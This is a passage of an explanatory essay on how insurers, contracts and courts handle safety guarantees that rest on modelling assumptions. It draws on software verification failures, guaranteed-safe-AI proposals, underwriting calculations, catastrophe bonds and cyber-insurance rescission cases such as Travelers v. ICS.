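# How insurers and courts price safety guarantees that depend on modelling assumptions

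## What a conditional safety guarantee is and who can be made to pay when it fails

A conditional safety guarantee is a statement that a system meets a safety requirement provided that certain assumptions hold. Engineers issue such statements about dams and ships, rating agencies issue a financial version about bonds, and computer scientists issue them about software, sometimes as mathematical proofs. Most serious safety claims have this form when written out in full. A crash-test rating, for example, tells a car buyer how well the car protects people in certain kinds of crash at certain speeds. When an assumption is false, the system may do harm even if all the calculations were right, and contracts, liability law and insurance determine who bears the loss. People who build, buy or insure such systems know this in advance, so the risk of a false assumption affects the prices and terms they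 agree to.

Binary search, a method programmers use to find a name in a sorted list, is a small example. The computer looks at the middle entry, discards the half that can't contain the name, and repeats. In the 1986 textbook *Programming Pearls*, Jon Bentley proved a version of it correct and then tested it. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) reported that Bentley's program had a bug, and that Bloch's own version for the Java programming language had the same one. The bug was in Java for about nine years before it broke somebody's program.

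The bug is in the line that finds the middle, which adds the lowest and highest positions still being searched and halves the sum. This is correct for mathematical whole numbers, but Java's standard integer can't go above 2³¹ − 1, about 2.15 billion, and a larger sum wraps round to a negative number. Suppose the search has narrowed to positions between 1.2 billion and 1.3 billion. The sum should be 2.5 billion, but the program gets roughly −1.8 billion, halves it, looks for an entry at position −0.9 billion, and crashes. Bentley's argument works only if the machine can hold the sum of any two positions. That was true of any list anyone was likely to have in the 1980s, since the fault needs about a billion entries, but it stopped being true as computers grew, so the guarantee lapsed without any change to the program.

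Even Bloch's first fix for the C language relied on behaviour that the C standard didn't guarantee. Bloch corrected it in 2008 after a reader pointed out the problem.

### The parts of a guarantee

Bentley's proof has the same four parts as any conditional guarantee. The requirement is that the program return the name's position or report that the name is not in the list. The model of the world is a machine with no limit on the size of its integers. Reasoning or testing connects the model to the requirement, and Bentley used both. The fourth part is the unchecked assumptions that came with the model.

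*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes the usual scheme for machine-checked proof. A verification program takes a model of the system, S, a model of its environment, E, and a property, Φ, and returns yes or no on whether S satisfies Φ in E. Because S and E are both models, a "yes" does not by itself establish that an actual car on an actual road will satisfy Φ.

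Seshia and colleagues propose that designers identify a set of assumptions, A, that is enough to guarantee the required property Φ and that the system can monitor while it runs. For a car that must keep a minimum distance from other objects, A might concern the speed of nearby vehicles or whether humans are driving them. Ideally A would be as weak as possible, since weaker assumptions hold in more situations, but they concede that designers may have to accept a stronger set that is easier to monitor.

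The clearest formal instance of a conditional guarantee comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper on how to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. On their definition, a guaranteed safe AI system comes with a guarantee built from three components:

- a *world model*, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world outside it
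- a *safety specification*, which is a mathematical description of the effects that are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which produces the guarantee, for instance as a proof or as an upper limit on the probability of failure

The guarantee is that the AI system satisfies the specification "with respect to the world model", so a verifier can establish that the probability of failure is zero in the model. The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of including too much.

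Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough by arguing that every strategy for making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This seems right as far as it goes. One of their own examples is a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. That record supports a failure rate of less than one in a million miles, but only if other people keep driving as they did during the test, and they may get more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. The test depends on an assumption, as a proof does, but nobody has had to write this one down, which makes it hard to monitor and harder to put in a contract.

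Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a way to discount a proof for doubts about the model. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a proof that covers n steps justifies confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the system will meet the specification in reality. Over a thousand steps, that is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but about 37% if ε is one in a thousand. These figures are lower bounds because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. The proof doesn't supply ε, so somebody has to estimate it separately, and an insurer setting a premium has to make much the same kind of estimate.

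### Three ways to fail

When a system with a safety guarantee causes harm, the reasoning may have been wrong, an assumption may have been false, or the requirement may not have covered that harm. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer checks, provides recent examples of each.

In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a flaw in the reasoning itself. According to Lean's release notes (2026), before the fix a malicious program could make the core checker accept a proof of any statement, including false ones.

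The other two kinds of failure both occurred in lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how an AI agent tested the program on awkward input over 105 million times. The agent found no memory faults in the proved code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. When asked for a large enough block of memory, the runtime could set aside a tiny one and then read far too much data into it. This was an assumption failure, because every Lean proof depends on the runtime being correct. The agent also found that a 156-byte archive file with a false declared size of several exabytes would crash lean-zip. Nobody had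 specified how the part that reads archives should behave, so the crash did not contradict the compression theorem.

Two studies with small samples have counted where formally verified software fails. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) searched three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs for more than eight months and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the layer that connects the proved code to networks and disks, where the surroundings didn't behave as the proofs assumed. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. They found none in the protocols that the developers had proved. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) examined thirteen vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries. Nine were in unverified code and four were in the specifications and proofs, including one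 false proof. Proved code can still have faults, but most of those in both studies were outside it.

A false assumption can be hard to distinguish from broken reasoning. In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which presents a very short "proof" that Lean marked as checked. Lean's core checker worked correctly, but the proof used an option that makes Lean trust the output of compiled code, and on one obscure operation the compiled code did not match Lean's own definitions. The false assumption was disclosed, because a standard command that lists what a proof depends on showed the extra item.

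The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight in June 1996. Its navigation software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, and a value related to horizontal speed grew too large for the space the software allowed it. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's report, explains that engineers had left the value unprotected because they reasoned that it was physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Board called that reasoning faulty. The failure could equally be blamed on a false assumption about the flight path, since the new rocket built up horizontal speed much faster than the old one. The navigation unit's requirements were arguably at fault too, because the project partners had agreed to leave the new trajectory out of them.

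When a safety guarantee fails and money is at stake, people will dispute whether the cause was faulty reasoning, a missing requirement or a false assumption, because a different party tends to be liable in each case. For faulty reasoning, it tends to be whoever did the reasoning. For a missing requirement, it tends to be whoever wrote the requirements, which is often the customer. If an assumption was false, everyone may have done competent work, and there may be nobody to claim from unless somebody promised that the assumption would hold or ought to have checked it.

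### Legal routes to payment

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that explains how existing law applies to new technology, published a legal statement on how English law treats non-deliberate harms caused by AI. The statement doesn't bind the courts. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, it mainly distinguishes responsibilities that a party takes on voluntarily, by contract, from liability that the law imposes whether or not the party agreed to it. These basic categories are old and widely shared, though some of the boundaries between them differ in other countries.

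**Breach of contract.** A party that breaks a contractual promise owes the other side damages for foreseeable loss. Usually only the parties to the contract can claim, as the law firm Laytons notes. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) lists the terms that mostly determine liability between AI suppliers and their customers: warranties, indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) and limits on liability. Contract is the most flexible route because the parties can choose who bears the risk of a false assumption. If a vendor promises that its search works on any list, the crash is a breach, however careful the proof. If the vendor promises only reasonable skill and care, the standard of a competent professional, it may owe nothing.

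A **negligence** claim needs no contract. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused foreseeable harm. The law firm Freshfields, in *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), explains that causation generally depends on whether the loss would have happened but for the defendant's conduct, which can be hard to prove when nobody can see how an AI system reached its output. When an assumption fails, much of the argument is likely to be about whether a competent person would have checked it. A programmer in 1986 could hardly be blamed for ignoring lists of a billion entries, but the same omission looks worse by 2006, when, according to Bloch, such lists were common at Google. English courts also seldom award damages in negligence for purely financial loss unless the defendant took on some responsibility towards the claimant, which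 limits claims against certifiers and rating agencies.

A claim for **misrepresentation** is about a false statement that somebody relied on. A careless speaker can be liable, but deceit, the fraudulent version, requires that the speaker lack belief in the statement's truth and intend others to believe it, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The wording of a guarantee matters a great deal here, because "This search is correct" is false, while "This search is correct as long as no sum exceeds 2³¹ − 1" is true even after the crash. A buyer's claim may therefore depend on whether the buyer received the conditions along with the conclusion. Kobeissi's complaint about the cryptographic libraries is partly of this kind, that users don't get a clear account of what the proofs don't cover.

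Product liability is strict, so an injured person must show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. In England the Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes it for death, personal injury and damage to private property. SCL reports the Taskforce's view that the Act typically covers AI only inside a tangible product and excludes pure software, though the Law Commission is reviewing the rules. Freshfields quotes the Taskforce as concluding that where product liability does not apply and no one is at fault, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", which means the victim bears the loss unless a contract shifts it.

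### Insurance, and what counts as a price

Insurance moves a loss to a company that agreed beforehand to take it in return for a payment called the premium. According to *Understanding Your Homeowners or Renter's Policy*, from the US regulators' association (NAIC), the premium and the limits appear on a policy's first page, before the insurer's summary of what it covers. The limit is the most the insurer will pay. Exclusions are kinds of loss that the policy doesn't cover, and conditions are requirements that the policyholder must meet for cover to apply. For example, a directory company might pay £20,000 a year to insure against losses from failed searches, with a limit of £1 million, an exclusion for faults in the operating system, and a condition that it keeps every list under a billion entries. If a list grows past a billion and the search crashes, the company will probably bear the loss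 itself, despite having paid every premium. Liability insurance, which covers what the policyholder owes to other people, generally pays compensation only when the injured party has a legal claim against the policyholder.

An insurer that doubts an assumption can raise the premium, make the assumption a condition of cover, exclude the loss, or refuse to offer cover. A supplier with the same doubt can charge more, narrow its warranty or cap what it will pay, and a court may later put a figure on the failure as damages. All of these are prices in a broad sense, because they change what it costs somebody to rely on something unchecked. Premiums alone can give a poor picture of them. Wilkie reported in *Bang! went $7bn research, pounds 500m in kit, 10 years' work* (1996) that the first Ariane 5 and its four scientific satellites had cost around £500 million and were uninsured. A research student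 who had hoped to use the satellites' data told Wilkie's newspaper that "no commercial insurer would touch it". The student may not have known the space insurance market well, but if that account is right, there was no premium to reflect doubts about the maiden flight, and the rocket's backers carried the whole risk.

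## How an underwriter puts a price on an uncertain assumption

When an insurer does offer cover, an underwriter decides whether to take the risk and at what price. The usual starting point is the expected loss, which is the probability of each possible loss times its size, added up. A system with a conditional guarantee can cause a loss while its assumptions hold or after one of them has failed. These cases never overlap, so their probabilities add. If A means that all the assumptions hold, then

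P(loss) = P(A) × P(loss given A) + P(not A) × P(loss given not A)

A proof gives a figure only for the chance of a loss when its assumptions hold. The underwriter has to use other sources to estimate the chance that an assumption fails and the chance of a loss if it does.

In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg used this formula to criticise very small estimates of risk. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is flawed. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. In their version, A means that the whole argument is sound, so it covers bad reasoning as well as false assumptions. An underwriter can also cover bad reasoning by counting "the proof checker works"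 as one more assumption.

### A $50 million example

Suppose a company wants a year's cover for a control system whose failure would cost $50 million. A proof shows that the chance of failure is at most one in a million if its assumptions hold. The underwriter thinks there is a 2% chance that an assumption is false, and a 10% chance of failure if one is.

- The proven part of the expected loss is 0.98 × 0.000001 × $50 million, or $49.
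- The unproven part is 0.02 × 0.10 × $50 million, or $100,000.

If the vendor tightens the proof's bound on failure a thousandfold, to one in a billion, the expected loss falls by less than $50. Halving the chance that the assumption is false saves about $50,000. Halving the chance that a false assumption leads to the loss, for instance by adding a backup that shuts the system down safely, saves the same amount.

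The proof is still worth having. Without it, the company might only have tests showing that the system fails less than once in a hundred years under the same assumptions, and the expected loss would be about $490,000 higher. Nearly all of that saving comes from getting the bound down to one in ten thousand, where the proven part contributes $4,900 to the expected loss, so tightening the bound further hardly affects the total.

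The 2% matters far more and is much harder to defend. It can come from assumptions that each look safe. If a guarantee rests on ten independent assumptions, each 99.8% likely to hold, the chance that at least one is false is about 2%.

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence on how often careful arguments go wrong. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all got the scrutiny that the top ones get, and treat retractions as a lower limit on serious flaws. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results had errors, mostly from rounding and transcription. An underwriter could use these rates only as a rough check that 2% isn't absurd, because scientific papers are not safety proofs.

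Doubt about an argument could in principle lower an estimate as well as raise it. Ord and colleagues accept this for risks in general, but point out that when the estimate is already tiny, almost any other value is higher.

### From expected loss to premium

The premium also has to cover the insurer's expenses and a risk loading, which is the charge for uncertainty and for the capital the insurer must hold. Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992), in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, talked to actuaries, the specialists who calculate premiums, and read their professional literature. They describe three ways to set the loading:

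- multiply the expected loss by a factor above one, chosen by judgement
- add an amount that grows with the spread of possible losses, as measured by the variance or standard deviation
- charge enough to keep the chance of using up a set amount of reserves below some limit

The literature gave little guidance on how large the factor or the added amount should be. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993), a later article on the same research, quotes the notes of an actuary who was pricing a 35% chance of a $100,000 loss. The actuary charged the expected loss, $35,000, when the probability was well established. When it was uncertain, the actuary multiplied that figure by 1.25, wrote "Conf factor" beside the sum, and charged $43,750.

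If expenses take 20% of each premium, the insurer can work out the price as

premium = (expected loss + risk loading) ÷ 0.8

For the control system, that is about $125,000 before any loading. The loading depends on what else the insurer covers. An insurer with only this policy would need $50 million available to pay a single claim, but one with many unrelated policies can use the same capital to back all of them.

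### A hundred policies and one assumption

Suppose the insurer sells 100 policies like this one. The expected loss is $10 million a year whether the systems rely on separate assumptions or all rely on the same one. But a shared assumption increases the accumulation risk, the chance that one cause produces losses on many policies at once.

If the assumptions are independent, a year has an 82% chance of no claims and a 16% chance of exactly one. Three or more claims happen in about one year in 900. The 1-in-100-year loss is two claims, or $100 million. This is the smallest total that annual losses have at most a 1% chance of exceeding.

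If all 100 systems depend on the same assumption, the insurer receives almost no claims in 98 years out of 100. In the other two years, the assumption fails for every policyholder at once, and on average ten of the 100 systems suffer the loss. The 1-in-100-year loss is ten claims, or $500 million.

To turn this into premiums, suppose the insurer holds enough capital to cover the gap between the expected loss and the 1-in-100-year loss, and investors want a 10% annual return on that capital. The 10%, like the 20% for expenses, is a round number for illustration.

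| | Independent assumptions | One shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Chance of a year with no claims | 82% | 98% |
| 1-in-100-year loss | $100 million | $500 million |
| Risk loading per policy | $90,000 | $490,000 |
| Premium per policy | about $240,000 | about $740,000 |

The shared assumption roughly triples the premium, although each system is as safe as before. It also makes the insurer's claims record misleading, because the more dangerous portfolio will usually have the better record. An insurer whose policies share one assumption has about a two-in-three chance of going twenty years without a claim, compared with about one in fifty if the assumptions are independent.

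The 1-in-100-year loss can also be misleading. Suppose that when the shared assumption fails, a single event causes either all 100 losses or none. The insurer then faces a $5 billion loss about once in 500 years. Its expected loss is still $10 million a year, but its 1-in-100-year loss is zero, so it would hold no extra capital if it looked only at that measure.

Shared assumptions are common in software, and Lean's runtime is one example. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to price AI cover and warns that losses could be correlated, because more than 80% of deployments depend on three providers of AI models.

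Doubt about a probability can link policies that otherwise have nothing in common. Hogarth and Kunreuther give an example with two independent risks and two equally credible experts, one of whom puts the chance of each loss at 10% and the other at 30%. If the insurer knew that the probability was 20%, the chance of two losses would be 4%. But if one expert is right about both risks and the insurer can't tell which, the chance is the average of 1% and 9%, which is 5%. The expected loss is the same, but two losses together are more likely because an error in the estimate affects both policies. With a hundred policies the effect is much larger. An underwriter who uses one figure for the chance of assumption failure across a whole portfolio therefore adds an assumption of their own that every policy shares.

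### How underwriters price doubtful numbers

Three surveys reported by Kunreuther and colleagues suggest how insurance professionals handle such doubts. In the survey of actuaries, 463 of the 1,165 people contacted sent valid answers. One scenario was a warranty on 100,000 computers, covering a $100 repair that each had a 1% chance of needing, so the expected cost was $1 per computer. The researchers varied whether the 1% was well established and whether the computers would break down independently or all together.

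When breakdowns were independent, the median price was about $1.05 if the probability was well established and $2 if it was doubtful. When all the computers would break down together, the corresponding prices were about $1.22 and $11. Only 14 to 22 actuaries priced each version, so the figures are rough, but the jump to $11 is unlikely to be due to chance. It also conflicts with the standard economic theory of choice under risk. Hogarth and Kunreuther show that, under that theory, only the average probability should matter when either every computer breaks or none does, because the insurer is in effect making one bet. Six other actuaries said they would refuse to insure the risk, and all six had received versions with doubtful probabilities.

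For the survey of underwriters, the researchers wrote to 190 randomly chosen insurance companies and got 171 questionnaires from 43 of them. One scenario was liability cover for an underground tank of toxic chemicals, with a best estimate of a 1% chance of a leak that would cost $1 million. The expected loss was $10,000, and the researchers asked for premiums without expenses or profit. The averages, from 32 underwriters, were:

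| | Well-established probability | Doubtful probability |
|---|---|---|
| Known size of loss | $17,500 | $27,000 |
| Uncertain size of loss | $24,400 | $32,300 |

Here, the probability was doubtful if experts disagreed widely about the 1%, and the loss was uncertain if it could be anything from nothing to $2 million. Doubt about the probability alone added $9,500 to the premium. Kunreuther and colleagues estimated that testing a tank cost about $1,000, so a test that settled the question would pay for itself many times over, unless it found a leak. They suggest that insurers require such inspections. The same reasoning should apply to checking an assumption in a safety proof, as long as the underwriter trusts the check.

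Reinsurers, who insure insurers against large losses, also charged more when probabilities were doubtful, but only 123 of the 1,390 people contacted gave valid answers, so the researchers also interviewed some reinsurance underwriters. Preliminary results suggested that these underwriters would usually still offer cover, perhaps at a higher price, if experts disagreed about a probability or the risk was unfamiliar. They tended to refuse at any price if they couldn't tell how good their information was or suspected that someone was withholding an important fact. If that holds for safety guarantees, a vendor may pay a higher premium for disclosing a doubtful assumption but risks being refused cover if it hides one.

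Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, compared how insurers price imprecise estimates and conflicting ones. They asked 80 people at US insurers, mostly actuaries, to price a year's cover for homes where a fire, flood or hurricane would cause a $100,000 claim. When two modelling firms agreed that the annual probability was 1%, the average premium was $1,281. It was 25% higher, at $1,596, when both firms gave a range of 0.5% to 2%, and 30% higher than the $1,281 premium, at $1,668, when one firm estimated 0.5% and the other 2%.

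This is weaker evidence of caution than it looks. The researchers matched the scenarios using the geometric mean of 0.5% and 2%, which is 1%, but the plain average is 1.25%. An insurer who used the plain average would therefore raise the price by 25% without charging extra for doubt. The researchers also tried a comparison based on the plain average, but miscalculated the expected loss as $1,125 instead of $1,250. The median premiums are more convincing. They rose from $1,000 when the firms agreed to $1,500 for the range and $1,925 for the disagreement, which suggests that the typical respondent did add something for doubt.

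The insurers' views of the modelling firms depended on the hazard. For house fires, where insurers have plenty of data, all the respondents considered both firms competent when the firms agreed, but only 60% did when the firms disagreed. For hurricanes, about half of those who saw the two firms agree on exactly 1% thought something was unusual about the estimates. A very precise figure for a poorly understood risk may make an experienced underwriter suspicious.

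All of these answers concerned hypothetical policies, so nobody stood to lose money by pricing them badly. But there are reasons to expect insurers to charge for doubt in real markets too. Hogarth and Kunreuther describe the winner's curse: when several insurers estimate the same uncertain risk, the one that underestimates it most tends to quote the lowest price and win the business, so each has a reason to add a margin. *Ambiguity and insurance*, a theoretical working paper, models an insurer that must keep its risk of ruin acceptable across a range of estimates. The paper identifies general conditions under which an insurer with more doubt must hold at least as much capital.

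Some of the charge may be duplication, though. An actuary may add a margin before passing a figure to an underwriter, who adds another without knowing about the first. Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that insurers require both people to record their adjustments.

### Catastrophe models and bonds

Insurers have long relied on models that might be wrong, because few have enough claims from rare disasters to price the risk from claims alone. A catastrophe model for hurricanes, for example, simulates many possible years of storms, estimates the damage to the buildings an insurer covers, and adds up the claims. The estimate holds only if the model is right about how often storms form and how well buildings withstand them.

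An underwriter can compare several models as a precaution. Ord and colleagues argue that a second argument reduces the remaining doubt if it is independent of the first. If two models each have a 2% chance of being seriously wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.04%. If they rely on the same storm records and make the same assumption about the climate, that chance could be close to 2%. After seven major hurricanes struck the US in 2004 and 2005, some modelling firms and insurers revised their models to reflect a possible increase in climate-related risk, according to Cabantous and colleagues. Comparing those models beforehand would have helped little if they all relied on the assumption that the past was a reliable guide.

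An insurer can raise its price to allow for model error. If a model puts the annual chance of a loss at 1%, but the insurer thinks there is a 10% chance that the real figure is 5%, the price should start from 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 1.4%. That adds 40% to the expected loss before any charge for capital.

Catastrophe bonds let insurers pass some of this risk to investors, and they give a visible price for it. The investors' money is held in safe assets, and they receive the interest plus a payment from the insurer called the risk spread. If a defined catastrophe occurs, some or all of their money goes to the insurer. Investors often compare bonds by the multiple, which is the spread divided by the expected loss that a model predicts. For example, a bond with a modelled expected loss of 2% a year and a spread of 5% has a multiple of 2.5. Evans (2026) reported in *Cat bond market breadth expands*,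 for the trade news site Artemis, that most new bonds have a modelled expected loss between 1% and 3%.

The multiple reflects both how much investors distrust the model and what they charge for putting their money at risk. Suppose investors in that example think there is a 10% chance that the model is wrong and the expected loss is really 8%. Their own estimate of the expected loss would be 2.6%, so doubt about the model would explain only 0.6 of the 3 percentage points between the modelled loss and the spread.

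Catastrophe bond prices in 2026 show how much the supply of capital matters. Multiples kept falling in the first half of the year (Willard, 2026, *As cat bond loss multiples tighten*). The market's average yield, including interest on the safe assets, was 9.29% in July. It fell to roughly 8.9% in August, 13% lower than a year earlier (Artemis, 2026, *Catastrophe bond market coupon falls 4.5% in August*). By early November, risk spreads had reached their lowest level since 2017 (Evans, 2026, *Cat bond risk spreads fall to lowest level since 2017*). They fell further that month, despite a slight rise in the last week.

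Part of the autumn decline was seasonal. Willard (2026), in *Despite softening spreads, cat bond risk premium remains among widest available*, attributes the lower prices to record inflows of capital. By late November investors held $67.6 billion in outstanding bonds, by Artemis's count. When capital is this plentiful, lower multiples are poor evidence that anyone trusts the models more. A fall in the price of AI cover could likewise come from investor demand rather than better assurance.

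Cyber catastrophe bonds are the newest type, and their models have the shortest history. In *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer*, Woods and Wolff quote Ty Sagalow of the insurer AIG on how it priced its early cyber policies. AIG treated an attack that knocked a company offline like a fire, and asked technology executives how often such attacks might happen and how long recovery would take. Sagalow called the result "a complete guess". The policies were profitable, with AIG reportedly paying out only 11% of about $100 million in premiums.

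That margin did not last. Ransomware was the largest source of cyber claims from 2018 onward, and AIG's claims costs on US cyber policies rose from 36% of premiums in 2018 to 131% in 2021. Several other insurers had claims costs above their premiums in 2020 or 2021. Insurers had learned little about ransomware from years of low claims, because it was still uncommon when they set their prices.

Woods and Wolff date the first cyber catastrophe bond to 2023. Insurers sold two more in the last quarter of 2025, including the largest yet from the specialist insurer Beazley, according to Artemis' *Q4 2025 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026). The main danger for investors in these bonds is a fault or attack that spreads through technology that many policyholders share. Investors have to use models to estimate the probability of such an event, with very few past cases to go on.

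## How insurance policies turn assumptions into terms of cover

An insurer that doubts an assumption can write the policy so that the policyholder bears the loss if the assumption is false. In the $50 million example, an insurer that paid only while the proof's assumptions held would take on $49 of the expected annual loss and leave the other $100,000 with the policyholder. A premium of about $61 would cover the insurer's expected claims and expenses, but the policy would be nearly worthless to the buyer.

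Insurers turn assumptions into terms of cover mostly through statements in the application, warranties and conditions, exclusions, and sublimits, which are lower caps on one kind of loss. These devices differ in how much of the loss they leave with the policyholder and in what the insurer or policyholder has to prove.

### Statements in the application

An applicant's answers record some of the assumptions behind the insurer's price. If an important answer was false, the insurer may be able to rescind the policy, which means treating it as if it had never existed. The insurer then normally returns the premium and pays no claims, even ones unrelated to the false answer.

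The Illinois General Assembly's *Misrepresentations and false warranties*, a section of the state's insurance code, has a fairly typical rule for when a false statement can void a policy. The statement must appear in the policy or the written application. The insurer must also show either that the policyholder meant to deceive it or that the falsehood materially affected its acceptance of the risk or the hazard it took on. In an opinion on FindLaw, a federal appeals court repeated the Illinois rule that even an innocent misrepresentation can void a policy.

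A well-known cyber case under this rule is *Travelers v. International Control Services* (2022). International Control Services (ICS) was an electronics manufacturer in Decatur, Illinois. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) reports that hackers used an administrator's username and password to attack ICS with ransomware in December 2020. When ICS applied to the insurer Travelers for cyber cover, it disclosed the attack and said it had improved its security.

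Travelers asked ICS about its use of multifactor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code sent to a phone. *Cyber Insurance, Rescission, and Damages Exposure* (Dedman, 2023) describes ICS's answers. On 10 March 2022 the company's president signed an attestation that ICS required MFA for web-based email, for all remote access to its network, and for administrators' access to servers and network equipment. The form listed these controls as the minimum for getting a policy. In its 31 March application, ICS again answered "Yes" for administrators but put "N/A" for remote access by employees and third parties. The second answer seems inconsistent with the attestation, and an underwriter who compared the two forms might have asked about it. Travelers issued the policy, effective 4 April, with a $1 million limit and a $22,193 premium.

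On 25 May attackers hit ICS with ransomware again. Travelers investigated and alleged that ICS had MFA only on its firewall, and none on the server that the attackers reached. On 6 July Travelers sued to rescind the policy, saying it would never have issued the policy had it known this.

No judge decided whether that allegation was true. On 26 August the two companies jointly asked the court to rescind the policy, and the court did so four days later. The order's central term, quoted by Dedman, barred any payment under the policy to anyone for past, present or future claims. ICS therefore lost its cover for the attack, and its directors lost any protection the policy gave them. Insurance Journal reports that the parties agreed to a dismissal with prejudice, which prevents either from bringing the same claim again, and that each paid its own costs.

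Bortnick and Meer, in *Practical Implications of Travelers v. ICS*, date the lawsuit to 26 July, but Dedman and Insurance Journal give 6 July. Bortnick and Meer describe an agreement recording that Travelers *asserted* that it had relied on incorrect statements. Dedman writes of the "ruling obtained by Travelers", which could suggest that a judge had decided who was right. An agreed outcome sets no precedent, so the case doesn't establish that a wrong answer about MFA is material. It may still have frightened other policyholders into checking their forms, and Dedman considers its practical effect arguably as important as a decision that courts could cite.

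A contested rescission is harder to win. The law firm Simpson Thacher's *Insurer Entitled To Rescission Of Policy Based On Material Misrepresentations* (2025) describes one that succeeded. Call One, a telecommunications company, left a question blank on a 2018 renewal form and so failed to tell its insurer, Berkley, that Chicago was auditing its taxes. One of Berkley's underwriters testified to relying on the form, but the court held that this wasn't enough, because the underwriter hadn't said that Berkley would have refused the application or charged more. The court still rescinded the policy, because a reasonable person who knew of the audit would at least have reconsidered the premium. It rejected several of Berkley's other reasons for not paying, so Call One probably lost its cover because of the blank answer.

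Other insurers have failed to prove materiality. In *Direct Auto v. Koziol*, as described by the law firm Traub Lieberman, a driver hadn't disclosed a second car that would have raised the premium by 35%. An Illinois appeal court refused to treat the higher premium as proof of a greater risk. That ruling is hard to reconcile with *Call One*, although the second car was insured elsewhere, while the audit in *Call One* was itself a sign of future trouble. In New York, Travelers proved that a building contractor's application contained false statements but not that they were material, according to Mealey's *Judgment Denied In Travelers’ Suit Seeking To Rescind Insured Contractor’s Policy* (2024). Mealey's reported that the judge left materiality for trial in July 2026.

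If the applicant's answer was true, the insurer carries the risk, even if the question was poor. *Insurers Made MFA Standard. Now They Need To Ask Which Kind* (Hinton, 2026) describes a manufacturer that required MFA on every account and still lost £150,000. It allowed codes by text message, and an attacker captured its chief financial officer's login details. The firm could truthfully have answered "yes" to the usual question. It could probably also have signed the Travelers attestation, which gave a texted code as an example of a valid second factor. Insurers want to assume that a stolen password won't let an attacker in, but a "yes" about MFA is only rough evidence of that.

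### Warranties and conditions

Most answers on an insurance application describe the policyholder on the day of signing, but a warranty is a promise by the policyholder that something is true or will stay true while the policy runs. Under a condition precedent, the insurer owes nothing until the policyholder meets the condition. Both terms put the risk of a false assumption on the policyholder, and traditionally the insurer has to prove only that a breach occurred.

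The English case *De Hahn v. Hartley* (1786) shows how harsh a warranty could be. The policyholder had warranted that a ship sailed from Liverpool with at least 50 hands. She left with 46 and took on six more in Anglesey a few hours later. An enemy captured her off Africa long afterwards. The insurer paid the claim, but later recovered the money because the warranty had been breached.

Open Casebook's *Information Transfer* points out that a strict warranty gives applicants a stronger reason to tell the truth. It also reduces adverse selection, the tendency of worse risks to buy cover when insurers can't tell them from better ones. The disadvantages are more spending on investigations and a greater chance of penalising a policyholder who knew no more than the insurer did. The second disadvantage matters a lot for safety guarantees, because when an assumption behind a proof fails, the vendor,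 the buyer and the insurer may all have believed it.

Strict conditions also appear in modern cyber policies. In 2013 Cottage Health, a hospital group in California, bought one with a $10 million limit from Columbia Casualty. It told the insurer that it installed security patches within 30 days, replaced factory settings on its systems and reassessed its exposure to threats at least once a year. Columbia Casualty's *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment, Rescission and Reimbursement of Defense and Settlement Payments* (2016) quotes a term in which Cottage "warrants, as a condition precedent to coverage" that it will maintain every control named in its application, which it therefore had to do for the whole year.

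Between October and December 2013, the medical records of about 32,500 patients were open to anyone on the internet. Columbia paid $4.125 million to settle the patients' lawsuit and more than $1 million in other costs, but reserved the right to reclaim all of it. It alleged that a server still had a factory setting that allowed anonymous access, that some software was so old that no patches existed for it, and that Cottage had no vulnerability scanner. Under the condition as written, any one of these failings might have been enough for Columbia to reclaim the money, although only the factory setting clearly explains how the records got out.

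### Exclusions

An exclusion leaves the rest of the policy in force. The insurer normally has to prove that the exclusion applies, and courts tend to read ambiguous wording against the insurer. How hard the exclusion is to prove depends largely on the words that link the loss to the failing.

Besides the condition, Columbia's policy had an exclusion for any loss "in any way involving" a failure to maintain the controls in the application. This wording required only a very loose connection between the failure and the loss. But the exclusion didn't apply if an employee had negligently bypassed a control, so Columbia alleged that the controls had never existed.

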